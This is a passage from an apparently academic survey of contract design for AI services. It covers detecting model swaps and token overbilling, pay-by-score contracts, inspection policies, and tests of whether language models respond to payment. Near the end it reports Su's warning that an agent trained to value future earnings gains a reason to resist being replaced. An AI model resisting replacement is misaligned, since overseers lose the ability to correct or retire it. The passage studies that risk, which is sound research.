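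Ezra and colleagues use this rule to find the best linear contract in polynomial time when the attempts are independent. As the agent's share rises, the reservation values change in a simple way, so the order of attempts changes only a limited number of times. An algorithm can also find the best general contract quickly if the number of possible results is fixed. Even with three possible results, a linear contract can do worse than the best general contract by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of attempts available.

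If the attempts are not independent, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum unless P = NP, even if each attempt can only succeed or fail. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds then depends on how much the attempts overlap, which produces the same hard submodular rewards as in the earlier section on combinable actions. Repeated attempts by the same AI model are probably not independent, since a model that has failed on a record once is more likely to fail on it again.

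## Paying AI providers by measured quality

The hospital group in the first section pays its AI provider a fixed price per token, which gives the provider a reason to run a cheaper model than the one the group asked for. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) estimates that the electricity to generate a million tokens costs $0.64 for the largest Llama 2 model (70 billion parameters, or 70B) and $0.18 for the smallest (7 billion, or 7B). Because the two models' answers were about equally long, a provider that secretly replaced the large model with the small one would cut its electricity cost by about 70% and lose only about 4% of its revenue.

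The group could try to catch such swaps, or it could pay in a way that makes them unprofitable.

### Catching a swapped model

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested the main ways of detecting a swap from outside. One swap it studied replaces a model with a quantized version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely and costs less to run. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing did no better than guessing. Benchmark scores barely changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and a quantized version 77.8%. A statistical comparison of many answers sometimes worked, but not when the provider swapped the model for only 20% of requests. In that case it flagged the provider about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would wrongly flag an honest one.

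Token probabilities give stronger evidence, but many providers withhold them, and the auditor needs its own copy of the model for comparison. Secure hardware can certify which model is running, but the provider has to agree to install it. In a test on a busy server, it reduced output by less than 3%.

Newer audits are good at detecting when a provider has completely swapped one model for another. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), Miao, Huang and colleagues repeatedly ask a service to make simple choices, such as picking a number from a list. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the auditor can compare the answers with those from a trusted source. With 250 requests, costing less than 5 cents in total, the audit detected most swaps among 16 models. An audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different model 78% of the time, but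 flagged the same model only 8% of the time when its output was set to be slightly more or less random. It also flagged the same model 61% of the time when only the reasoning effort had changed, though reducing that effort is another way for a provider to save money.

These audits are meant for checking resellers, because the developer's own service can act as the trusted source. A hospital group that buys directly from the developer has no such source. A dishonest seller might also recognise the test questions and use the right model only for those.

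The best field evidence of model swaps comes from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked 24 models sold by three such services, and 11 failed an identity test. One Gemini model answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through the resellers. Failing the identity test does not prove a swap. The resellers also break the developers' terms of use, so the results are weak evidence about mainstream providers.

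### Overstated token counts

A provider can also run the right model but overstate the number of tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", and the provider bills for four. The customer can't tell from the text, because the word looks the same however it is split into tokens.

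If the provider must disclose the model's token probabilities, it can only report ways of splitting the text into tokens that the model might have produced. Finding the longest such split is NP-hard, but a simple shortcut still let a provider overcharge. For a small Llama model with a high randomness setting, the overcharge reached 11.2% when the model chose among tokens covering 99% of the probability at each step. It fell to 0.28% when the tokens covered 90%.

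Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that, if the bill is a sum of token prices, only charging per character removes the provider's incentive to misreport tokens. The provider can always report a token as separate characters, so the token must cost the same as its characters. But charging per character doesn't stop the provider from running a cheaper model or writing longer answers.

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* shows how a trusted auditor with access to the token probabilities can catch misreporting. After each answer, the auditor compares the reported number of tokens with the average number the model would use for that text, raising a running score if the reported number is higher and lowering it if it is lower. The score starts at 1 and, for an honest provider, stays at 1 on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. In the experiments, dishonest providers'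 scores reached 20 within about 70 answers.

Bills are harder to check for models that reason before answering. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) reports that most major providers bill for the reasoning tokens but show the customer only a summary. The customer therefore can't count the characters in the full reasoning text. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls padding this hidden text "token inflation". All this work shows that providers could profit from misreporting, but not that they do it.

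### Turning a test into a contract

A statistical contract scores each answer and pays according to the score, which can come from automated tests of a program or from another AI model acting as a judge. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) reports that charging per token or by subscription is still the norm, but that several prominent providers now promote payment by results.

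The size of the payment depends on how well the scores distinguish the models. Suppose the provider can run a good model or a cheap one, and the good model costs b more per answer. The principal passes or fails each answer and pays B for a pass. The false positive rate is the chance that the cheap model's answer passes, and the false negative rate is the chance that the good model's answer fails. If R is the sum of these two rates, the good model's pass rate is 1 − R higher than the cheap model's. By the earlier formula for an agent that either works or shirks, the smallest B that gets the provider to run the good model is b/(1 − R).

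Any contract whose highest payment is B can be written as B times a test that may give partial passes. The contract with the lowest maximum payment, or budget, therefore comes from the test with the lowest R. Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld proved this equivalence for an agent with two actions in *Delegated Classification* (2023). Their agent is a firm that trains a classifier, for example to decide which patients a hospital should admit, and it can save money by using less training data. The principal pays according to the classifier's accuracy on examples she has held back. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, the test with the lowest R passes exactly those scores that are more likely when the agent makes the effort than when it doesn't.

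A principal who instead cares about her average payment needs a different test. She pays B whenever the good model passes, so her average payment is b/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the false positive rate divided by the true positive rate (the chance that the good model passes).

If the cheap model passes 50% of the time and the good one 70%, R is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and ρ is 5/7. The principal has to pay 5b per pass, or 3.5b on average. The provider would get 2.5b on average with the cheap model, so the difference of b just covers the extra cost of the good one.

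When answers are scored only pass or fail, one contract minimizes both the budget and the average payment. With more scores, the principal may have to choose between the two goals. Suppose the cheap model's answers are poor, fair and excellent with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the good model's with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Paying for both fair and excellent answers requires a prize of 3.33b and costs 3b on average. Paying only for excellent answers requires a larger prize, 5b, but costs only 1.5b on average. This matches the earlier rule of paying only for the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio.

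### When the principal doesn't know the costs

A provider usually has several models that are cheaper to run than its best one, and it keeps its costs private. Saig and colleagues assume that the principal knows only an upper limit b on what the provider could save by switching from the best model to another. They call a contract cost-robust if it gets the provider to run the best model whatever the exact costs are.

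The principal should plan for the case where every alternative saves the provider the full b. A contract that deters the provider in this case also works if the savings are smaller, and she can't safely pay less because this case might be true. When all the savings are equal, the most tempting alternative depends only on the scores, so she looks for the test that minimizes the largest error over all the alternatives. With R and ρ now standing for these largest errors, the lowest budget is again b/(1 − R) and the lowest average payment is b/(1 − ρ).

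If every alternative saves the provider between a and b, the cost-robust budget is at most b/a times what the principal would need if she knew the costs. In an experiment with the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of CodeLlama, a model for writing programs, the alternatives saved about $0.46 and $0.40 per million tokens, so the extra payment for not knowing the costs could be at most about 15%. On two sets of programming problems, it was 14.9% and 14.7%, close to this limit.

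All the models passed more often on MBPP than on the other set, but the gap between the 70B model and the others was smaller, so the contract had to be more expensive. Similarly, pass rates of 0.8 and 0.9 require a payment of 10b per pass, twice as much as rates of 0.5 and 0.7.

Saig and colleagues also computed contracts for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations in which GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10. The provider could run any of three sizes of Llama 2. These models are long out of date, but the contracts show how much the terms depend on what the principal wants to minimise.

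| What the principal minimises | Average payment per million tokens | Highest payment | Increase in the minimised amount from not knowing the costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payment, if pay never falls as the score rises | $4.82 | $12.23 | 15% |
| Highest payment, if pay never falls as the score rises | $5.48 | $6.63 | 8% |
| Average payment, with no such rule | $0.92 | $73.40 | 7% |

The contract in the second row pays nothing for the lowest scores, a base amount for the middle ones and extra for the highest. The one in the first row pays only for the highest scores, but even it costs over seven times as much as the 70B model's electricity, because the models' scores overlap so much. The last contract's low cost may be unreliable. Its figures imply that it pays about once in 80 answers, and with only 80 conversations in the data, the models' scores may differ by chance in the range it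 pays for.

### Errors in the expected scores

All these contracts assume that the principal knows how often each model gets each score. In *Delegated Classification*, she estimates this from a small pilot study. Even a slight overestimate of the classifier's accuracy made the firm switch to the smallest possible training set, while underestimates worsened the results only gradually.

As with the earlier contracts that pay just enough, an error in one direction does much more harm than an error in the other. A prize of 5b fails if the good model's true pass rate is 69% instead of 70%, so the principal is safer underestimating the gap between the models.

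Benchmarks can be too small to measure this gap well. HumanEval, the harder set of programming problems, has 164. With that many independent tests of each model, a measured gap of 0.2 has a margin of error of about 0.1, so the right prize could be from about 3.3b to 10b. Reducing the margin to 0.02 would take about 4,400 tests of each model.

The provider may also have a model that the principal doesn't know about, such as a quantized version of the good one. If MMLU were the score, the gap of 0.33 percentage points that Cai and colleagues measured would require a payment of about 300b per correct answer, which is hardly worth paying to prevent such a small loss of accuracy. But Cai and colleagues warn that quantization might also affect a model's safety or introduce biases, which payments based on accuracy would not reflect.

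### Judges that make mistakes

Random errors by the judge only make the contract more expensive. If the judge reverses one verdict in ten, the pass rate of 0.5 stays the same, the pass rate of 0.7 falls to 0.66, and the prize rises from 5b to 6.25b. The principal can also pay for a better evaluation, as the next section explains.

The problem is worse if the provider can cause the errors. Suppose it adjusts the cheap model's style to suit an AI judge, which raises the pass rate from 0.5 to 0.65 without making the summaries more accurate. The prize then has to be 20b. If the adjustment raises the rate to 0.7, no contract based on these verdicts can get the provider to run the good model. The principal can include the adjusted model among the provider's alternatives only if she knows about it.

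It is harder to game automated tests of a program with an answer that only looks good, but the tests can be too narrow. MBPP has three tests per problem, and a provider that knew them could write a program that passes all three without solving the problem in general.

### Providers that mix models

A contract based on benchmark scores may not suit the work the principal needs. Saig and colleagues acknowledge that real requests are much more varied than benchmark questions. If the principal pays according to a public benchmark, the provider can recognise the questions and use the good model only for those. She should therefore score the real work, or questions the provider can't distinguish from it.

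Even then, the provider sees each request before it chooses a model. Suppose half the hospital's records are simple. The cheap model passes 70% of the time on simple records and 30% on difficult ones, while the good model passes 80% and 60% of the time, so their averages are still 50% and 70%. With a prize of 5b, using the good model on a simple record brings in only 0.5b more on average, which doesn't cover its extra cost of b. On a difficult record it brings in 1.5b more. So the provider uses the good model only for difficult records, and 65% of summaries pass instead of 70%. To get the good model for every record, the principal has to double the prize to 10b. This raises her average payment per record from 3.25b to 7b, so she may prefer to accept the mixture of models.

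Mixing also matters if the principal scores answers in batches, which gives her much stronger evidence. Out of 100 answers, about 50 pass on average with the cheap model and about 70 with the good one. If the provider had to use one model for the whole batch, a prize of 104b for at least 61 passes would be enough to make it choose the good one. The principal would pay about 102b on average, compared with 350b if she paid for each pass. But a provider that can mix models would use the cheap one for about a fifth of the answers, because it would still usually reach 61 passes.

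The principal can prevent this by requiring 70 passes and raising the prize to 183b. Her average payment is then only about 100b, but a provider that always runs the good model gets nothing for 45% of its batches. A small provider might not be able to take that risk.

### Customers who can leave at any time

A batch contract also requires the customer to stay until the end of the batch, but many AI customers can cancel at any time. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* shows that the option to cancel can make both payment per pass and payment for a perfect record fail.

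Suppose a customer pays for each pass but leaves after the first, perhaps because it needs only one proof of a theorem. The provider gets a single payment whichever model it runs, so it chooses the one that reaches a pass at the lowest cost. In data from a leaderboard for AI agents, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 61% of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 50%, but Opus cost about 3.4 times as much per attempt. On average, the first pass therefore costs as much as 5.5 Sonnet attempts if the provider runs Opus, and 2 if it runs Sonnet. No price per pass can get the provider to run Opus for this customer.

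For a fixed number of tasks, the contract with the lowest average payment pays only if every task succeeds. If the customer leaves after the first failure, this contract never pays, so the provider again runs the cheap model.

The paper therefore looks for the contract with the lowest budget that makes the good model more profitable whenever the customer might leave. The optimal contract is again a test multiplied by a prize, but the test now uses the likelihood ratio of all the scores so far. The required budget grows if the good model costs more or if its scores are harder to distinguish from the cheap model's. When the principal doesn't know the score distributions, she can use an approximation based only on the scores she has seen.

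## Deciding when to inspect the work

The contracts in the previous section leave out the cost of scoring, but a careful evaluation can cost far more than the work. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark for question answering, having a person compare an answer with a reference answer costs about $0.30, while generating the answer with GPT-4o costs less than half a cent.

If the principal has to evaluate every answer, the cost of evaluation affects only whether she should offer a contract, not which contract is best. If she can choose which answers to evaluate, the contract also has to specify how she chooses.

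### Adaptive contracts

In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig and colleagues study a principal who first gets a free but coarse signal about the work, such as its length. She can then pay for an inspection, which gives her a second measure of quality. An adaptive contract sets three things before the agent starts:

- which signals the principal will inspect;
- the payment for each signal she doesn't inspect;
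- the payment for each combination of signal and inspection result.

Suppose a free check passes 50% of the cheap model's summaries and 70% of the good model's, as in the previous section, and the good model costs the provider 1 more per summary. A second check has the same pass rates, errs independently of the first, and costs the principal 1.

| When the principal inspects | What she pays for | Average payment | Average inspection cost | Total |
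|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | passing the free check | 3.50 | 0 | 3.50 |
| Always | passing both checks | 2.04 | 1 | 3.04 |
| Only after a pass | passing both checks | 2.04 | 0.70 | 2.74 |

The cheap model fails the first check and passes the second 25% of the time, and the good model does so 21% of the time. The principal would never pay for that combination, so she has no reason to inspect a summary that has failed the first check.

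Dye (1986), in *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies*, studied a principal who sees the agent's output and can then pay to investigate further. In a variety of settings, the best policy was to investigate only if output fell below a critical level. The example above reverses this rule. Dye assumed, among other things, that the agent dislikes risk, whereas the provider here doesn't mind being paid only for the strongest evidence.

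### When inspection uses up the surplus

In an ordinary contract setting, if some action creates positive welfare, the principal can always earn a positive profit with a linear contract. Saig and colleagues show that this fails when she has to pay to see the result. In their example, the agent can shirk at no cost, which produces nothing for the principal, or work at a cost of 1, which produces a value of 2 for her. The free signal is the same whatever the agent does. An inspection costs 1 and reveals the agent's action.

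To get the agent to work, the principal has to inspect and pay 1 for good work. She spends 2 in total and keeps nothing, although the work creates welfare of 1. She can't offer a share of a reward she hasn't seen, but if she could see it for free, offering half would get the agent to work and leave her 1.

### Finding the best policy

Once the principal has decided which signals to inspect, a linear program finds the best payments, as in the basic model. Choosing the signals is the difficult part, because with 100 possible signals she has 2^100 sets to choose from.

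Saig and colleagues show that she can ignore most of these sets if the agent has few actions. With n actions, some optimal contract still has at most n − 1 positive payments. She never needs to inspect more than n − 1 signals, because inspecting a signal is a waste if no payment depends on the result. With three models and 100 signals, she has to solve only 5,051 linear programs for each model she might want. The problem is also easy if there are few signals, however many models the provider has, since ten signals give only 1,024 sets.

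The problem is also easy if the signal and the inspection result are independent given the agent's action, and both satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property, meaning that better results are stronger evidence of a costlier model. To induce the costliest action, the principal needs to pay for at most one signal and one inspection result. She can try inspecting each signal in turn and keep the cheapest contract.

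Outside these cases, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum unless P = NP. The proof again starts from a network of points and links:

1. Each point is a possible signal, and every signal is equally likely whatever the agent does.
2. Each link is a free way of shirking. Honest work costs the agent almost nothing.
3. Inspecting a point exposes the agent if it shirked using one of the links that end there. A tiny payment for passing is then enough to deter that kind of shirking.
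4. The principal must therefore inspect at least one end of every link. The points she leaves uninspected have no links between them.
5. Each point she inspects costs her 1 on average, and honest work is worth slightly more than the number of points. She keeps about 1 for every point she doesn't inspect.

With five points in a ring, she has to inspect three and keeps about 2. If one central point is linked to the other four, she inspects only the centre and keeps about 4. Finding the best contract means finding the largest set of unlinked points, which is NP-hard even to approximate. (The construction has one extra signal that would expose every kind of shirking, but inspecting it costs more than the work is worth.)

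The hard cases need many signals and a separate way of shirking for every link, so they are weak evidence that the problem is hard for a provider with a handful of models. Without the monotone likelihood ratio property, finding the exact optimum is NP-hard even if the inspection is just a second, independent draw of the same signal.

### Rare checks and huge payments

A principal might try to save money by inspecting at random. In the example where inspection uses up the surplus, suppose the principal commits to inspecting with some probability and pays only when an inspection shows that the agent worked.

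| Chance of inspection | Payment for good work, if inspected | Average payment | Average inspection cost | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The agent expects the same pay in every row, so it always works. The principal can always do better by inspecting less often and paying more when she inspects. But if she never inspects, she can't reward good work. She can therefore get as close as she likes to keeping 1 but never reach it, so there is no best contract.

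Saig and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the principal would need a costly inspection to do as well as she would if inspections were free. The limit is what she would keep with free inspections, so a fast algorithm can compute it. But a contract close to the limit is impractical. The agent has to accept a tiny chance of an enormous payment, and the principal has to be able to afford that payment. The agent also has to trust her to inspect as often as she promised, even though each inspection costs her both the fee and the prize.

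### Two restrictions that restore a best contract

Under one restriction, an inspection can only lower the agent's pay. This suits inspections that look for faults, such as a security review of a program. In the same example, a principal who inspects half the time needs a prize of 2, so she must also pay at least 2 when she doesn't inspect. That costs her 2.5 in total, more than the work is worth.

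The other restriction is that the principal can commit to payments but not to a probability of inspecting. The agent then believes that the principal will inspect at random only if the principal is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. For that, her payment without an inspection must equal the inspection cost plus her average payment after an inspection. If she inspects half the time, she again needs a prize of 2, so the payment without an inspection has to be 3. Under either restriction, her highest possible profit in this example is zero.

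Random checks can still help in other cases. In an example from Saig and colleagues, the principal sees a signal about the agent's work and can inspect the work at a cost of 1. The action the principal wants costs the agent 1, and the agent has two free alternatives. One produces a good signal less often than the wanted action, so paying for a good signal can deter it without inspection. The other produces a good signal as often as the wanted action but does worse on inspection, so the principal has to inspect often enough to deter it.

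| What the principal can do | Chance of inspecting a good signal | Pay without inspection | Pay for a good inspection result | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always or never inspect a signal | 100% | – | 16.67 | 6.6 |
| Inspect at random, but only to lower pay | 62.5% | 13.33 | 13.33 | 6.375 |
| Inspect at random, without committing to a probability | 52.5% | 10.52 | 15.87 | 6.315 |
| Inspect at random, without either restriction | close to 0 | varies | grows without limit | just above 6 |

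The saving is 3% to 4% in this example. Saig and colleagues prove that under either restriction, random inspection is never worse for the principal than a fixed policy, but they have no tight bound on how much it can save. If she can't commit to a probability, finding a good contract is still NP-hard in general. If she can commit but inspections may only lower pay, the difficulty of the problem is unknown.

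### Short answers and long ones

Saig and colleagues tested adaptive contracts on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The provider could run GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o. The free signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the inspection was the $0.30 comparison with a reference answer from GPT-4 Turbo. They assumed an answer was worth $2 to the principal if the judge preferred it to the reference and nothing otherwise.

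Under the best contract, only short answers are inspected. The contract pays $0.47 for a short answer that the judge prefers and $0.03 for any long answer. GPT-4o gives short answers only 11% of the time, so inspections cost about 3 cents per answer on average. The payment for long answers deters the provider from running GPT-3.5 Turbo, because that model gives short answers almost twice as often as GPT-4o.

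Under the adaptive contract, the principal keeps $1.00 per answer, 14% more than the about $0.88 it keeps under the best fixed scheme. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen explain that the fixed scheme pays by length alone. Length doesn't usefully distinguish GPT-4o from GPT-4o Mini, so the principal settles for GPT-4o Mini. The provider also gains from the adaptive contract, earning between 4 and 5 cents per answer after its costs instead of almost nothing.

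When the researchers resampled the prompts 100 times, the adaptive contract beat every fixed scheme in about 90% of the samples, usually by 1.5% to 21%. It still had an advantage when they made inspections five times cheaper or five times more expensive.

A provider that can control the length of its answers could undo these gains. Under this contract, a short answer from GPT-4o earns about $0.22 on average and a long one $0.03. Suppose the provider made every answer short and the judge still preferred 46% of them, the current rate for GPT-4o's short answers. The principal would then have to inspect everything and would keep only about $0.40. Saig and colleagues acknowledge that providers can game signals based on length.

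### Testing code in two rounds

The second experiment used SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents fix reported bugs in real software. The provider could run any of six OpenAI models. The principal wanted it to run GPT-5, which fixed 65% of the bugs, but the provider was tempted to use GPT-5 mini, which fixed 59.8% at about an eighth of the cost. The principal always ran two tests and could then pay for eight more.

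As testing became more expensive, the principal's best policy changed from running the second round only if the work passed both of the first tests to running it only if the work failed both, and then to never running it. The models' success rates and costs imply the following figures, on a scale where running GPT-5 costs 140.

| When the principal runs eight more tests | Average payment | Chance of running them | Cheapest policy if the eight tests cost |
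|---|---|---|---|
| After two passes | 216 | 42% | less than about 540 |
| After two failures | 379 | 12% | about 540 to 3,400 |
| Never | 797 | 0% | more than about 3,400 |

GPT-5 fails both of the first tests much less often than it passes both, so inspecting failures requires less testing than inspecting passes. But it also provides weaker evidence, so the average payment is higher.

The policy in the middle row matches Dye's rule, but its contract is strange because it pays only if the work fails the first two tests and then passes the other eight. That happens about once in 256 jobs with GPT-5, so the payment has to be about 97,000. A provider that knew which tests came first would fail them on purpose.

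Saig and colleagues also varied the number of tests. When each test cost 125, they found it best to run three tests first and 17 in the second round. By the same calculation, the cheapest contract in this case inspects only after three failures and pays about once in 35,000 jobs. The experiment illustrates the theory's tradeoff between inspection and payment, but a hospital group or a software company would need a limit on the size of payments to use such a contract.

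The optimal policy still inspected at most one signal when test results depended on each other or the success rates included random errors. More dependence between tests made the second round less informative and the contract more expensive.

### Inspecting the action

A principal may instead be able to check what the agent did. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) studies an agent that chooses how much effort to make and whether to take a costly safety step. Skipping the step sometimes causes a disaster. The principal pays the agent a share of the reward and inspects at random. An inspection shows whether the agent took the safety step but not how much effort it made, and an agent found to have skipped the step gets no pay.

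Suppose the work brings in 10 on average and costs the agent 1, and the safety step costs another 1. Skipping that step causes a disaster 5% of the time, in which case the agent isn't paid. Without inspections, the principal would have to pay 20 on average for the 5% risk of losing that pay to deter the agent from skipping the step, but the work brings in only 10. With inspections, she can choose between paying more and checking more often.

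| Cost of an inspection | Average pay | Chance of inspection | Principal keeps | Agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.05 | 46% | 6.11 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 4.10 | 20% | 2.63 | 2.10 |

Fallah and Jordan prove that when inspections become more expensive, the principal inspects no more often than before and pays the agent at least as large a share. If the safety step itself becomes more expensive, she also pays at least as much, but she may inspect more or less often, because the higher pay gives the agent more to lose. With n effort levels, an algorithm finds the best combination of pay and inspection in about n log n steps.

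The paradox of ever rarer checks doesn't arise in this model because an inspection can only take pay away, and the agent's share can't exceed the whole reward.

The table also shows that an agent can gain by being hard to inspect. In a case study by Fallah and Jordan, a principal has a limited number of inspectors and many agents that differ only in inspection cost. She may leave many of the costlier ones uninspected and motivate them with higher pay instead. An AI provider that keeps its systems closed might benefit in the same way.

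The principal may also have to choose which actions to check for. Suppose a task can succeed or fail, she and the agent agree on an action, and she withholds payment if she finds that the agent took a different one. A fast algorithm finds the best fixed set of actions to check. Random checks can be better by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of actions. The best random scheme is also easy to find if inspection costs are submodular, meaning that each extra check costs less the more she already makes.

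For AI services, inspecting the action means finding out which model ran. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit in which the provider gives cryptographic evidence of how it produced a small random sample of answers, without revealing the model. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the audit detects only 1% of the dishonest answers it examines, auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95% chance of catching the cheating. This is a tiny fraction of the requests for a service that handles billions a day. The system slowed the service by only about 1%.

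The audit works only if the provider agrees to take part and can't tell an auditor's requests from ordinary ones. Inspecting the result doesn't require the provider's cooperation, and it can reveal a bad summary even when the right model wrote it. But the result is only noisy evidence of which model ran, so the principal usually has to pay the provider more than its costs.

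## What payment can and cannot do for work delegated to AI

The case for paying AI agents by results rests on four premises:

1. Someone bears the cost of good work and wants the payment.
2. The outcome the principal measures is the one she values.
3. She can commit to the payments she promises.
4. She knows roughly what the agent might do.

If all four hold, the results in the earlier sections apply to AI agents as they do to people.

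### Who wants the payment

An AI service involves two possible agents, the provider and the model. The provider is a company that pays for the computing and keeps the profit, so the first premise holds for it. The model is a program with no expenses and no use for money, and it responds to pay only if its training or the surrounding software makes it do so. The contracts in the previous two sections mostly pay the provider.

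Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen concede that treating AI agents as profit-seekers partly conflates them with their providers. They defend the assumption because providers may build their own trade-offs into their models. Their example is Claude Code, a coding tool that recently got worse at complex engineering tasks. Its creator attributed the decline to letting the model decide how long to think and setting its default effort level to medium, both of which saved computing. This suggests that a provider's costs can affect how hard its agent works, but not that the agent would work harder if a user offered it more money.

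Offering a model money seems to have little effect. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues gave 23 language models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table. Promising payment for each correct answer had no detectable effect. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), a prompt about money slightly lowered one small model's average performance score, from 5.11 to 5.01.

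Language models respond to contracts inside games. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which language models played both principal and agent. The principals preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust, and more deliberation brought the players closer to the equilibrium. But effort in such a game is only a move the model selects. A model can work out which move a paid player would make and still not work harder on a real task when offered money.

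### Testing whether an agent responds

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes a way to measure whether an incentive works. Its elasticity is the percentage change in the principal's return on her spending divided by the percentage change in the incentive, with everything else held fixed. If a 25% larger bonus raises the return by 5%, the elasticity is 0.2. Su also sets three conditions for a real incentive:

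- the principal can set it, and the agent can observe it before acting;
- it depends on checked results and not on the agent's own claims;
- it changes what the agent can do or what it gains.

A promise of money in a prompt does not meet these conditions because no actual payment backs it. Computing credits that an agent earns through good work and can spend later might meet them.

Su tested two models on 60 tasks, for a total of 240 runs. Telling the models that their bonus and continued employment depended on success changed the success rate from 90% to 87%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.62). When Su sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model and allowed a second try, the success rate was 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. The models already solved nearly all the tasks in three of the four categories, so only the 15 scheduling tasks left much room for improvement.

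The second result shows that a stronger model with a second try does better, which is not evidence that agents respond to incentives. The extra resources depended on the value of the task, not on the agent's past performance, so they fail Su's own second condition. Elasticity has a similar weakness, because a bigger computing budget can raise the principal's return even if the agent ignores how it earned the budget. A better test would compare agents with the same resources now but different rewards to gain later.

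A developer could train a model to care about such rewards. But Su warns that valuing future earnings also gives an agent a reason to resist being replaced. Developers can avoid this by rewarding good work directly in training, as in reward shaping.

### Choosing a model and a token budget

If the agent wants the payment, a contract can influence both which model it runs and how much computing it uses. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study an agent that makes both choices and pays for its own tokens. The principal sees only the quality of the work and pays a share α of its value.

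With x tokens, a model produces work of quality M(1 − e^(−kx)), where M is the best it can do and k measures how quickly it gets there. Each token costs the agent c, in the same units as quality. The agent adds tokens until the last one earns exactly what it costs, which happens when αMk·e^(−kx) = c. Writing τ for c/(Mk) turns this into e^(−kx) = τ/α, so the quality is M(1 − τ/α). If the share is below τ, even the first token costs more than it earns, and the agent does nothing. The principal keeps

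(1 − α) × M(1 − τ/α) = M(1 + τ − α − τ/α),

which is highest at α = √τ.

Suppose M is 100 and τ is 0.04. The best share is then 0.2, the quality is 80 (80% of the model's best), and the principal keeps 64. If she ran the model herself at the same cost, she would use twice as many tokens, as she would for every τ, and get a quality of 96. Total welfare would then be 83.1, compared with 73.6 under the contract.

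Now suppose the agent can also run a cheaper model with M = 70 and τ = 0.01.

| Share α | Agent's choice | Quality | Agent keeps | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | cheaper model | 63.0 | 4.7 | 56.7 |
| 0.20 | cheaper model | 66.5 | 11.2 | 53.2 |
| 0.30 | better model | 86.7 | 17.9 | 60.7 |

The agent switches to the better model at a share of about 0.30, where its share of the extra quality just covers the extra cost. The principal does best by paying that share. If she instead paid 0.2, the share the formula gives for the better model, the agent would run the cheaper one. She doesn't need to pay the higher share if the better model also has the lower τ, because the agent then prefers that model at every share that gets it to work.

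Sreenivas and Larson measured how the accuracy of several small open models rises with the number of tokens they use on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. Reasoning models often spend hundreds of tokens before they get any answers right, which acts as a fixed cost. On MATH, one such model could reach 75% accuracy but needed about 1,000 tokens before it got any answers right. At the prices in the experiment, no share, even 100%, would make the agent choose it over a model that could reach only 50%.

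A bandit learner then took the role of the agent. In each of 2,000 rounds, it saw a random share and chose a model and one of 21 token budgets. It earned that share of its accuracy on 16 questions, minus the cost of the tokens. The table shows the share at which it learned to switch models in four of the pairings.

| Questions | Models | Predicted share | Learned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Llama 1B and 3B | 0.37 | 0.41 |
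| MATH | DeepSeek 1.5B and 7B | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| MMLU-Pro | DeepSeek 1.5B and Gemma E4B | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma E2B and E4B | 0.34 | 0.29 |

In four other pairings, the agent used the same model at every share, as the theory predicted. A second learner played the principal on MATH. It tried 21 shares over 3,000 rounds against the trained agent and settled close to the predicted best share.

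The learner was programmed to maximise pay minus cost, so the experiment assumed the first premise. The experiment shows that such a program can find its best response by trial and error. When Sreenivas and Larson asked a much stronger language model to make the two choices instead, the model it chose broadly matched the theory, but the token budget it chose did not.

### Work that the measure leaves out

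In 1991, Holmstrom and Milgrom extended the hidden-effort model to an agent with several tasks, some of which the principal can't measure. Suppose a provider spends ten minutes of computing on each medical record whatever the contract says, because it has already reserved the machines. It can use the time to look for false statements in the summary or for missing facts. If it spends five minutes on one kind of error, it finds 7 out of 10, and if it spends all ten minutes, it finds all 10.

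Under a flat fee, the provider has no reason to prefer one kind of error, so it may as well split its time evenly, as the hospital group asks. It then finds 14 of the 20 errors. If the group instead pays for each false statement corrected, because it can't count missing facts, the provider spends all ten minutes on false statements. It finds 10 of those instead of 7, but none of the missing facts. The measured result improves by more than 40%, but the summaries are worse because the total number of errors found falls from 14 to 10.

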